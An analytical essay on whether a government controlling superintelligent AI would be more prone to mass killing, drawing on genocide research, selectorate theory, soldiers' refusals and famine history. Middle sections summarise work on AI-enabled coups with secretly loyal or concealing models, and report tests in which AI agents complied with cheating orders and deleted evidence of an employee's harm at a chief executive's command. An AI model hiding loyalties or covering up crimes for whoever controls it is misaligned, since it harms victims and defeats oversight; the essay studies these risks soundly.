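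In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army's high command began a campaign against suspected communists, but officers oversaw most of the killing rather than doing it themselves. Islamic youth groups armed with swords and scythes joined in, as did civilians with local grudges. The victims included labour organizers, Chinese traders and peasants who had gained from land reform. The army could restrain its allies when it wanted to. Once General Suharto had taken power and the communists were no longer a threat, the violence eased, although some Islamic leaders wanted to continue.

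Rwanda's government had less control in 1994. Senior officials probably planned the genocide in the capital, but the *interahamwe* militia and ordinary men whom the militia forced to take part carried out much of it. Many of these men had already done compulsory labour and served on civilian patrols, so part of the organization already existed. Some local officials resisted at first. The government mobilized enough people to murder unarmed Tutsis across the country, but a Tutsi-led rebel army drove it out within months.

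Ahram relies on case histories, so he cannot say how much a militia adds to a country's risk. But the cases do show that a government with a poor army can still be dangerous. They also make the finding about divided security forces harder to apply, because an independent gendarmerie that can refuse an order may protect people, while a gang of young men with machetes may not. Protection seems to depend on whether the extra organizations can obstruct the ruler and have some reason to do so.

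### The year before

Regime type and military strength change slowly, so they help little in predicting when killing will begin. In *Triggers for Mass Killing*, a report for a research group funded by the US government, Valentino (2016) looked for events that might help more. He examined all 32 domestic, state-led mass killings that began between 1990 and 2013 and deliberately killed at least 1,000 civilians. For each case, he recorded what had happened in the first, second and fifth years before the killing began. For comparison, he also drew ten years at random from other high-risk countries.

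| Event | Year before | Second year before | Fifth year before | Other high-risk countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New national leader | 44% | 16% | 9% | 20% |
| First major attack or coup attempt | 50% | 25% | 6% | 10% |
| New opposition movement or major opposition success | 53% | 41% | 19% | 10% |
| Protests of 10,000 people or more | 53% | 34% | 28% | 40% |

New leaders and first attacks were much more common just before a mass killing than at other times. Protests were almost as common in high-risk countries where no killing followed, so they are a poor warning sign, even though Valentino judged them the main trigger in eight cases.

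None of these events makes mass killing likely by itself. Suppose that a high-risk country has a 3 percent chance of a mass killing starting in any given year, and that Valentino's figures for new leaders hold exactly. By Bayes' rule, the chance then doubles to about 6 percent in the year after a new leader takes over.

Chesler and Verdeja (2025), in *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing*, tested seven possible triggers across all countries from 1989 to 2017. Their method, event coincidence analysis, checks whether killing follows a type of event more often than chance would predict. The main triggers were coups, particularly successful ones, and serious government losses on the battlefield. Both effects were stronger in autocracies with little rule of law and considerable political instability. Killings by rebels, fighting that spilled over from abroad and most kinds of protest did not systematically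 set off mass killing, though violent protests had a weak effect in autocracies.

The two studies broadly agree that governments tend to begin killing when they are losing a war or have just taken power, and when little can stop them.

Sri Lanka in 2009 is an exception. Valentino attributes that killing to a fall in the rebels' strength, which gave the army access to civilians it suspected of supporting them. He calls this an opportunity shock, because it made killing easier without making the government more afraid. He also considered whether a sudden increase in a government's own military strength might have the same effect, and saw no evidence of it in his cases. This is mildly reassuring about governments that acquire powerful new technology, but it comes from 32 cases, none of which involved anything like the jump in power that superintelligent AI could bring.

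### Causes, records and foreign victims

Small numbers are a problem throughout this research. Valentino's comparison group contains ten country-years, so the 20 percent in his table represents two new leaders and the 10 percent represents a single event. Studies of state failure start from a larger sample, but it includes few genocides, and recoding a few cases could change a result.

Causation may also run in the other direction. A ruler who already plans to kill has good reason to close the legislature and dismiss the judges first, so the weak checks may be partly a result of the plan. Chae tries to address this by measuring democracy and military capacity a year before the killing, but that does not help if the ruler began planning two years before it. Easterly and colleagues got much the same results when they used earlier values of democracy and income. Civil war could also cause both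 the killing and the loss of checks, without either causing the other. Easterly and colleagues call their results "suggestive associations", a description that roughly fits most of this work.

Uneven record-keeping, however, probably biases the comparison against democracies, because free societies are more likely to record their massacres, while dictatorships can keep some of theirs out of the history books. Better records might therefore show democracies to be even safer, relative to dictatorships, than they now appear.

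Democracies would be safer, at least for their own citizens. Valentino excludes foreigners killed in wars between states and in colonial wars, so his data don't measure how governments treat people abroad. Easterly and colleagues include colonial massacres, and in the nineteenth century these reverse the usual pattern of democracies killing less. The correlation between democracy and mass killing was +0.42 in that century and −0.16 in the twentieth. Relatively democratic countries were conquering colonies, and the people they killed had no vote, nor did the Native Americans whom settlers and soldiers killed within the United States.

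This is poor evidence that democratic governments are kinder, because a government can treat millions of voters well without being benevolent. Colonial governments had many of the same institutions at home, which protected their citizens but did little for people who could not use them. The excluded minorities Chae describes fit the same pattern a century later.

### Governments, or rulers under threat?

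Having a government is a poor predictor of mass killing because every country has one, while new episodes begin at an average rate of only about 1.9 per 100 state-years. An unchecked ruler under threat is a much better predictor. That description fits the autocracies in Harff's study of state failure, the dictatorships with strong armies in Chae's, and the regimes that had just lost battles or seized power in Chesler and Verdeja's. It also explains why Saudi Arabia, which had few checks but no comparable rebellion, did not have a massacre on the scale of Sri Lanka's.

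The formula explains when killing starts better than how far it goes. Stalin had no armed rival inside the Soviet Union in the 1930s, and Mao had already won his civil war when he launched the Great Leap Forward. Counting imaginary threats would not solve the problem, because nearly every dictator would then be under threat and the formula could not be used to tell them apart. Harff's emphasis on ideology explains these cases better. Both rulers had a plan for remaking society, and by then hardly anyone could make them abandon it.

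Premise 2 therefore needs a small correction. Great power under weak checks has not usually been enough to cause mass killing, but it has made killing much more likely once a ruler had a reason for it. A threat to his position was only one such reason. A government that used superintelligent AI to secure itself might have less to fear from coups and lost battles, but that security would not stop a ruler from killing to carry out a plan.

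## Why rulers have needed other people, and whether AI ends that need

A ruler who decides to kill people or seize power needs others to do the work. Someone must draw up the lists, drive the trains, guard the prisoners and collect the taxes that pay the guards. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan, go on strike or join a rival. According to Premise 3, sole control of superintelligent AI would remove checks on a government. In a dictatorship, the ruler's need for other people's cooperation is probably the most important check, because it can work where courts and elections do not.

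A ruler's order passes to a general, then to his officers and their troops, and at each step someone weighs the consequences of obeying against those of refusing. The consequences of refusing depend heavily on what everyone else does. A soldier who disobeys alone can expect a court martial, but if his whole regiment disobeys, there may be nobody left to arrest him. An army can therefore obey a hated government for decades and then stop within a day.

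Workers and taxpayers have leverage too, but it works more slowly. A strike may take weeks to hurt a government and a fall in revenue may take longer, but both eventually make it harder to pay the army. Officials have leverage because they know what the government is doing and can tell others. A ruler who understands this avoids giving orders that people might refuse, and orders never given leave no trace in the historical record. Counting refusals therefore understates how much dependence on other people restrains rulers.

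### Whom a ruler has to please

The best-known formal version of this idea is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a simple two-candidate election, *W* is just over half the voters, while in a military junta it may be a few dozen officers.

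A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash and monopolies, or with public goods, such as roads and safety, which benefit everyone. Suppose he has $1 billion to spend. If his coalition has 1,000 members, he can give each of them $1 million, which will buy a lot of loyalty. If it has 10 million members, each would get only $100 and would probably prefer a working hospital system. A leader with a large coalition therefore has a reason to provide public goods even if he doesn't care about the public.

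The size of the coalition also affects how loyal its members are. A rival may promise them places in his own coalition, but once in power he can pick other people. In the simplest version of the theory, a supporter who defects has a *W*/*S* chance of a place, which is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call this ratio the loyalty norm. With a coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of 1 million, the chance is one in a thousand, so supporters stay with the leader they have.

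AI soldiers and administrators that obeyed the ruler would shrink the size of his winning coalition (*W*). If *W* fell to one, the ruler himself, he would have nobody to reward, and people would get roads or hospitals only if he happened to want to provide them. Even a dictator with a tiny coalition normally needs a productive population to tax, but AI labour could remove that reason for restraint as well.

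However, selectorate theory is mainly about how leaders spend money, and a leader who can safely ignore people does not necessarily want them dead. The theory also mostly leaves out conscience, though some soldiers refuse to shoot because they think it is wrong, whatever the ruler pays them.

### What refusal has achieved

Several governments have fallen because troops refused orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to suppress the crowds mutinied and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. In Manila in 1986, government troops stopped in front of civilians shielding a military rebellion, more units changed sides, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled. In Moscow in August 1991, hardliners sent tanks into the city, but elite units did not storm the parliament building and the coup collapsed after three days.

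These cases are famous because refusal worked, but a government with many units can survive a few refusals. In Beijing in 1989, Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The leadership removed him, and other units opened fire on the crowds.

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a case in which refusal was unusually easy but saved hardly anyone. The Nazi authorities sent Reserve Police Battalion 101, made up largely of middle-aged men from Hamburg, to occupied Poland. Before the battalion's first massacre, at Józefów in July 1942, its commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task. A few accepted at once, and others found ways out after the shooting began. Those who refused suffered no serious punishment, but most of the men took part, and the battalion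 went on to shoot and deport Jews in enormous numbers.

Browning attributed much of this to conformity and deference to authority. Daniel Goldhagen, who studied the same battalion, blamed a deep German antisemitism. Under either explanation, the killers did not need everyone's cooperation.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether a crime needs everyone who receives the order to obey or only some of them. Suppose each person has a 40 percent chance of obeying, independently of the others. A coup that needs ten commanders to obey will get all ten about once in 10,000 attempts (0.4^10). A massacre that needs any 30 men from a company of 100 will find them about 98 percent of the time, and the officers can put the others on guard duty.

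People influence each other's decisions, which probably widens the difference between coups and massacres. Hesitation spreads during a coup because each commander is trying to guess which side will win. In a massacre of unarmed people the outcome is not in doubt, and a man who steps aside leaves his share of the shooting to his friends, which many of the men in Browning's study seem to have found shameful.

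The need for human participation has stopped some coups, but it has a poor record of stopping atrocities. Stalin, Hitler and Mao never ran out of people willing to carry out their orders. If AI made human participation unnecessary, the clearest loss would be protection against someone seizing power or keeping it illegally. The direct effect on mass killing might be smaller, because the protection against it was already weak. Mass killing could even become slightly less common, since Chesler and Verdeja found that coups are among its main triggers, and an army of machines might make coups rarer.

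### The cost of watching everyone

Rulers' dependence on other people also means that repression takes a lot of labor. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the usual example because it tried to watch an entire society using paper files and human listeners. A week has 168 hours and an officer works perhaps 40 of them, so listening to one home around the clock takes about 4.2 officers. Monitoring 1 percent of East Germany's roughly 16 million people individually in this way would have taken about 670,000 officers, not counting the work of typing transcripts.

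The Stasi watched people partly through informers, who could hear private conversations because they were already part of them. Informers were much cheaper than officers, but each was another person the state had to rely on, and an informer could invent a story, leave something out or warn a friend.

Suppose instead that software could listen to all 16 million people and flag one in a thousand each week for an officer to check. At two hours per check, this would take about 800 officers, well under 1 percent of the staff in the first calculation, for a hundred times as many targets. The flagging rate and the two hours are guesses, but the saving would still be large if both were several times too low. If an AI system could also do the checking, there would be almost nobody left to bribe or persuade.

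The Stasi still failed to save its government. In Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces assembled against tens of thousands of demonstrators and then let them march, and the Soviet troops in the country stayed in their barracks. The authorities knew that people were unhappy, but they had no one prepared to start shooting. Automated surveillance would not have solved that problem once the crowd had gathered, though it might have prevented the crowd from gathering. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a state with sufficiently advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it put real pressure on the government.

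### Coups without soldiers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and they identify three sources of risk.

One danger is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce obeys a single person or small group above the law. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one scenario, an army facing a rival power buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict. Leaders also have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff, and in an emergency they may get them with little scrutiny.

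AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty in one generation could pass to the next and eventually reach the army's systems. Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Deception in current systems is crude and easy to discover, but both deception and detection will improve, and it is uncertain whether detection will keep up.

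The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few people can use AI far better than anyone else's. They could use this advantage to build weapons, break into other people's systems or plan a conventional coup, even if the army had no robots. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as development costs rise, as companies withhold their most dangerous systems and as AI replaces the researchers who now need to use them. A government that merged several AI projects into one would narrow access further.

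This argument rests on scenarios, and nobody can yet test it against a record of AI-enabled coups. But it fits the history of refusal well, because the coups in which refusal mattered needed the cooperation of people who could say no, and AI with singular loyalty would replace those people. Forethought adds that successful coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, provided the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, so even a partly automated army could be dangerous.

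Soldiers would lose their leverage gradually. People would have to design, buy, install and maintain the machines that replaced the soldiers, and any of those people could object. A ruler's allies would have particular reason to object, because after the coup he could replace them with AI as well. Their chance of a place in the new winning coalition might then be close to zero. But they might not see this in time, especially if a war or a foreign rival gave them an excuse to hurry.

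### States that stop needing citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how the same result could come about without a coup. Following the historian Charles Tilly, it treats states' dependence on their people as an important reason governments became more responsive. A government that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights.

If AI did most of the work, a government could raise most of its revenue from AI companies. Citizens would have less labor and tax revenue to withhold, so the government would lose less by ignoring them. AI might also draft laws, interpret them and advise the politicians who vote on them, until few people could understand the laws well enough to challenge them. Life might seem to improve at first, with less crime and better services. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the government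 did.

The closest comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses such states to show how a government can become more independent of its citizens. The comparison is reasonable, but rentier states have turned out very differently from one another. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Saudi Arabia, Harff's example of an autocracy without mass killing, also lives largely on oil. Oil money may make a government less answerable to its citizens, but it does not by itself give the government a reason to kill them.

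Oil states still need soldiers, police, clerks and engineers, even if some come from abroad, so they show what happens when a government loses only part of its dependence on other people. We have no example of a state that has lost all of it.

Governments' need for citizens explains why they build schools better than it explains why they refrain from massacre. Even full dependence protects people unevenly, because a government that needs workers in general can do without a particular minority. Nazi Germany was desperately short of labour, yet it murdered Jews who could have worked for it.

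### How readily AI obeys

Whether AI would remove the check that human refusal places on rulers depends on whether AI would refuse too. In 2025 Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* that compared how people and AI systems respond to dishonest instructions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises the 13 studies, which had more than 8,000 participants.

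In one task, people see the result of a die roll and earn more money for reporting a higher number. Some participants wrote instructions for an agent to report for them. The same instructions went to AI models and to human agents, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. Another task used a game in which players can underreport their taxable income. The table shows how often each kind of agent complied with instructions to cheat outright.

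| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die roll | 42% | 93% |
| Tax game | 26% | 61% |

Both kinds of agent followed honest instructions more than 96 percent of the time, so the difference was not due to people being careless. The pattern also held for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.

Delegation also made the people giving the orders less honest. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95 percent were honest, but only 12 to 16 percent were when they could instead set a machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. This may be the more worrying result for governments, because an official who would never order a beating might well tell an AI system to keep a province quiet without asking how.

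However, the experiments tested cheating at dice, which is very different from murder, and the human agents could easily refuse. They lost only a small bonus by refusing, and no officer was pressuring them. Soldiers under pressure may be much more obedient, as Battalion 101 was, so the experiments probably exaggerate how much more likely soldiers are than machines to refuse wrongful orders.

In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models, both newer and older, a much more serious order. Each model acted as an agent monitoring staff messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive, and then messages a colleague that he is trapped in the basement and bleeding. The chief executive tells the agent that he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and orders it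 to delete the employee's messages.

In January 2026, Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of the 16 models. Twelve models suppressed evidence in at least half of their runs, and seven did so every time. The agents suppressed evidence in about two thirds of the 160 runs. Many agents' reasoning included the explicit aim of protecting the firm from criminal liability.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never deleted the messages. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs, while GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company, deleted the messages in all ten. Google's models changed much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed ten times and Gemini 3 Pro Preview nine. Better models do not automatically refuse more, but a developer can evidently produce one that does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also went along with cheating in the *Nature* experiments, so a model's obedience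 in small matters is a poor guide to its obedience in serious ones.

This was a single invented scenario, and some models may have realised that it was a test. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on hundreds of requests for help with gaining or removing power. The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the user gained power without anyone else losing it, and 23.6 percent of those in which the user took it from someone else. Within the second group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 percent when the user took power from an individual to 41.3 percent when the user took it from a whole society.

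This suggests that the models distinguish, at least roughly, between an ambitious employee and a would-be ruler. For unrelated requests that shifted no power, refusals did not rise with the number of people affected. But the models helped with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Average refusal rates for individual models ranged from about 1 percent to 35 percent, so a plotter could choose one that refuses less often.

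None of the requests mentioned illegal methods, so refusing was not always right, and the models might well have refused more often if asked to organise a coup. On the other hand, Martorell and colleagues tested the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and in a preliminary check on eight models, switching it on made them refuse less. They also found that models were more reluctant to help when the user claimed to be an AI agent. In a government run by AI, where one system passes orders to another, that reluctance could be a useful check, unless the agents learned to pose as people.

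The person who deploys a model can also weaken its resistance. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies, found that a simple authoritarian system prompt (the instructions an operator writes before any user arrives) greatly increased those tendencies. Only two of 17 models proved robust. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) drew on more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states and found that most of the 17 models tested would help with such work at least some of the time. Some made up details that made the propaganda more harmful than the original.

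### Could AI refuse better than a conscript?

Current models are poor evidence of how well developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders if they tried harder. A conscript who refuses to fire may be killed and may fear for his family, but an AI has no family for the regime to threaten. If training worked well enough, every copy would refuse the same unlawful order, however often an officer repeated it.

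Anthropic explicitly adopted this aim in the constitution it published in January 2026 for its model, Claude. It notes there that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many cooperating people, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". Anthropic says Claude should refuse to help in such cases, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. Refusal is an absolute rule for the most extreme and flagrant attempts to seize control. The constitution records only what the company intends, so evidence that Claude behaves this way has to come from tests such as Rivasseau's.

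If such training succeeded, it could provide protection where human refusal has been weakest. Officers can easily find the 30 willing men in a company of 100 because people differ. Copies of one AI model differ much less, so if one refused to take part in a massacre, the others probably would too, and the officers could not replace it. But the same similarity would make a failure far worse, because an argument or a forged document that persuaded one copy might persuade them all.

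An AI that refuses also does less than many of the soldiers in Petrograd and Manila, who changed sides. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining over taking drastic action, and its absolute rules limit what Claude may do but don't require it to stop anyone else. This is sensible, since few people would want an army of machines that could decide when to mutiny. But if an AI only declines, the ruler can look for another tool.

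Some buyers may not want an AI that judges its orders. Defense One (2026) reports that a US Department of War strategy from January requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". That wording would allow an AI that refused only unlawful orders, but it is unclear who decides whether an order is lawful when a president's lawyers have approved it and a court has not yet ruled. Forethought points out that existing military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for legal compliance.

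The most serious problem is that whoever controls the AI's training can remove its refusals. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies already use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which have few safety restrictions. A dictator who wants a more obedient human army has to purge officers and indoctrinate recruits, which takes years and may provoke the coup he fears. Replacing the software in an army of machines might take an afternoon. Premise 3 is therefore strong if the ruler controls both the AI's orders and its training, but considerably weaker if people he cannot dismiss or intimidate control the training.

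## Would power, wealth and better advice make a government benevolent?

Premise 4 is that controlling superintelligent AI would not make a government benevolent. An optimist can accept this and still expect far fewer atrocities. Governments have killed people because they felt threatened, wanted something the victims had, or had a plan for society that the victims did not fit. They have also killed people because rulers did not know, or refused to hear, that a policy was failing. Superintelligent AI could make a government secure, rich and well informed. If insecurity, scarcity and poor information caused most of the killing, a government of ordinary character might behave much better without them.

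Such a government's good conduct would depend on its circumstances, so it would not be benevolent in the sense this argument requires. But the people it would otherwise have killed might not care much whether its good conduct was conditional.

### Why abundance might help

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a century's worth of technological progress could more than double average incomes, and that AI and robot labour could raise them much further. Rich democracies now give only roughly 0.3 percent of their national income in foreign aid, which goes to people who can't vote for them. If their economies grew a hundredfold, the same share would equal 30 percent of their current income, so a government that cared only slightly about outsiders could still do a great deal for them.

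Abundance might also make rulers more willing to compromise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that most people dislike risking what they have, and that the US government's guidelines for cost-benefit analysis put this aversion at 1.4 on a standard scale. Suppose a ruler can settle with his opponents for 20 percent of a vast economy, or fight for all of it and keep 1 percent if he loses. If he wanted the largest share on average, he would fight whenever his chance of winning was above 19 percent. With a risk aversion of 1.4, he would value a share *c* in proportion to −*c*^(−0.4), and fight only if his chance was above about 83 percent.

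Some historical evidence supports the idea that wealth makes governments more benevolent. Richer countries fight fewer wars and are more often democratic, and Easterly and colleagues found fewer mass killings in rich autocracies than in poor ones.

However, the calculation assumes that the ruler wants things wealth can buy. If he wants everyone to obey him, a fifth of the economy may not satisfy him, however large the economy is. Even when generosity is cheap, he will help only people whose welfare he values at least a little. If he doesn't value it at all, he won't help them however little it costs, and if he hates them, AI will also make it cheaper to persecute them.

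### Fear and greed

In the early 1980s, Guatemala's army destroyed hundreds of Maya villages because it regarded the inhabitants as natural allies of left-wing guerrillas. A truth commission later estimated that the whole civil war had left more than 200,000 people dead or missing. It attributed 93 percent of the abuses it documented to the state and its allies.

AI might have removed much of the motive for these massacres. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that armies tend to kill indiscriminately when they can't tell who is helping the enemy. An army that could use AI to identify each guerrilla would have had less reason to burn whole villages. But the same system could have listed every villager who had ever fed a guerrilla. Fewer people would probably have died, but those on the list would have had almost no chance of escape.

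The commission also concluded that the Guatemalan state had deliberately exaggerated the military threat. A government that exaggerates threats to excuse its violence can still do so when it becomes safer.

King Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State for profit, as his private property, from 1885 to 1908. When demand for tyres made rubber valuable, his agents set quotas for villages, held women hostage until the men delivered the rubber, and sent soldiers against villages that fell short. AI would probably have removed this motive for forced labour, since factories could make the rubber and machines could do the work.

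But Leopold at least needed workers. A government that wanted only the land, for its minerals or as a site for power stations, would have no use for the people living there. Many settlers who drove Native Americans from their homes were in roughly this position. So AI could end the exploitation of people's labour and still leave governments with a reason to remove them. A very rich government could afford to pay them generously to move, but it would have to do so only if it respected their right to refuse.

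### Rulers with a plan

The Khmer Rouge won Cambodia's civil war in April 1975. Within days they began marching about 2 million people out of Phnom Penh to work in the countryside. They abolished money and markets, blew up the central bank, and persecuted former officials, educated people, Cham Muslims and ethnic Vietnamese. More wealth would hardly have softened a government that was abolishing money, and winning power didn't soften it either, since it started all this just after defeating its armed opponents.

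The leaders demanded three tonnes of rice per hectare, about three times the usual yield, and many people starved or died of overwork as a result. Better seeds and machines might have saved them, but would not have helped the people the regime wanted to eliminate.

AI might be able to talk fanatics out of their beliefs, but a dictator could refuse to have the conversation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months.

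The same paper notes that fascism was defeated by war rather than by argument, and that practical failure has usually limited how far people can follow a false belief. Wealth could weaken that limit. The Khmer Rouge wrecked their economy in less than four years, but a regime with superintelligent AI could hold equally false beliefs and still feed its army.

### The Great Leap famine

AI seems most likely to help governments avoid honest mistakes. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialization. The famine is the best test of what better information could do, whether or not the deaths count as killing.

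Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that the countryside had enough food on average. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 the paper estimates people needed to stay alive. But the food was very unevenly distributed, and death rates tended to be higher in regions that grew more grain per person.

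Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the government collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, using past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose planners mean to leave every farmer 200 kg of grain a year. They expect region A to grow 400 kg per person, so they take 200 kg, and they expect region B to grow 250 kg, so they take 50 kg. Both harvests then fall 15 percent short, about the size of the national fall in 1959. Region A grows 340 kg and keeps only 140 kg, while region B grows 212.5 kg and keeps 162.5 kg, so the people on the better land go hungrier. Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths.

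They attribute the rigid quotas to political tensions and to a state too weak to respond quickly to a bad harvest. If they are right, AI could have helped a great deal just by measuring the crops and recalculating the quotas.

In a preliminary draft, *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016) give a different explanation for the rigid quotas. They find that the government normally adjusted to bad harvests. After floods in 1954, it cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons and sent extra grain there. The adjustments stopped only in 1959 and 1960, and they think this was because Beijing did not know how bad the harvests were.

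Officials competed to please Mao with false figures. All 22 provinces in the data exaggerated their 1958 harvest, Jilin by 13 percent and Shandong by 308 percent. One rice yield claimed in Guangdong equals about 450 tonnes per hectare, more than forty times what good land produces today. National leaders expected some exaggeration but badly underestimated it. A vice premier told Mao that the 1958 harvest would be at least 375 million tons, but the actual harvest was about 200 million. Mao worried about having too much grain and proposed planting less. In 1959 China's net grain exports reached 4.16 million tons, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s.

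Fan and colleagues infer from how each level of government used its grain that provincial officials knew more about the famine than Beijing did. By 1959 the provinces were selling more grain back to peasants where the famine was worse, but the central government sent no systematic relief until 1961. Deaths then fell from about 10 million in 1960 to about 2 million in 1961, even though rural areas kept less food per person in 1961 than in the previous three years. This is strong evidence for the optimist, because much the same leaders saved many lives once they accepted the facts.

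But the government had caused much of its own ignorance. It had closed the private grain markets, where rising prices would have revealed a shortage, and it controlled the press. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao in 1959 to criticize the campaign and the widespread false reporting of yields, Mao purged him, and frightened local officials kept exaggerating. Peng's letter did not mention famine, so Mao might still not have known about it, but Peng had clearly warned him that the reported yields were unreliable.

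An AI would not fear for its career as those officials did, but its developers might fear for theirs. A ruler who disliked bad news could make them train the AI not to report it, much as he could make them remove its refusals. Fan and colleagues doubt that Mao would have accepted millions of peasant deaths, partly because peasants were the party's base of support. If they are right, information from a source he trusted might have brought relief a year or more earlier. But Rummel came to believe that Mao knew from the beginning, and if so, better information would have changed little.

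### What would stay scarce

The famine is also a problem for the abundance argument, because people starved even though there was enough food on average. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an automated economy and finds that falling production costs do not guarantee abundance. Access can remain concentrated among people who own assets and have money to spend, and a seller with market power can keep prices high even when production costs almost nothing. A government that controlled distribution could likewise withhold cheap food from people it disliked.

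Some things would stay scarce no matter how they were distributed. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that AI will make knowledge and many mental services more abundant, while land, energy, physical resources and human time will remain limited.

Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, revives the economist Fred Hirsch's idea of positional goods, which are scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as beautiful landscapes, Old Master paintings, status symbols and leadership jobs. Growth cannot end shortages of these goods, because if everyone becomes ten times richer, there are no more of them than before, and access still depends on having more money or better qualifications than other people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but also cites Tyssedal's *The Mirage of Abundance*,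 which argues that AI cannot end scarcity.

Governments kill for territory and power. However rich a country becomes, it has only one supreme ruler at a time. Leopold already had a throne and a fortune when he acquired the Congo, and he spent much of the profit on grand buildings in Belgium. Abundance might end hunger and forced labour, which would be an enormous improvement, but rulers would still have territory and power to fight over.

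### Lessons from oil

Sudden wealth may also change how a government behaves. The best evidence comes from oil states, which depend less on taxing their people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money helps governments buy support and pay for security forces, and that it makes a country richer without the education and skilled jobs that usually come with growth and help people organize.

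Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began keeping profits that had previously gone to foreign companies.

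If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. A government that owned the AI industry, or taxed it heavily, would resemble the oil states after the 1970s. Oil wealth seems more likely to keep an existing autocracy in power than to destroy an established democracy, so the comparison is more worrying for China than for the United States. But AI could supply a much larger share of a government's income than oil does in most countries.

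These studies measure democracy, which is only indirectly related to benevolence. Unearned income does not always make rulers stingy. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits, even though those citizens have little power to remove their rulers. But the same governments have often treated migrant workers harshly, so their generosity depends on whom the rulers regard as their own people.

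### What power does to people

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues ran experiments to test whether power makes people behave worse. Leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers, and could choose options that increased their own pay but reduced the group's total. In the first study, of 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers or more freedom to decide.

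The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. People who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the corrupting effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both great power and high testosterone. The hormone result deserves more caution than the main one, because small studies of hormones and behavior often fail to replicate.

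Other research suggests that power doesn't affect everyone the same way. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that power made people more selfish if being moral was not central to how they saw themselves, but less selfish if it was. This partly conflicts with the later experiments by Bendahan and colleagues, which found that honesty gave little lasting protection, though neither study directly replicated the other.

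The experiments assigned power to people who had not sought it, which makes it easier to separate the effects of power from the character of those who pursue it. The results are a reason to doubt that power would make a ruler kinder. But the participants controlled small sums for a short time, and the worst they could do was take money from strangers, so we can't estimate from the results how much worse someone would become after years in command of a superintelligent AI.

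### Who reaches the top

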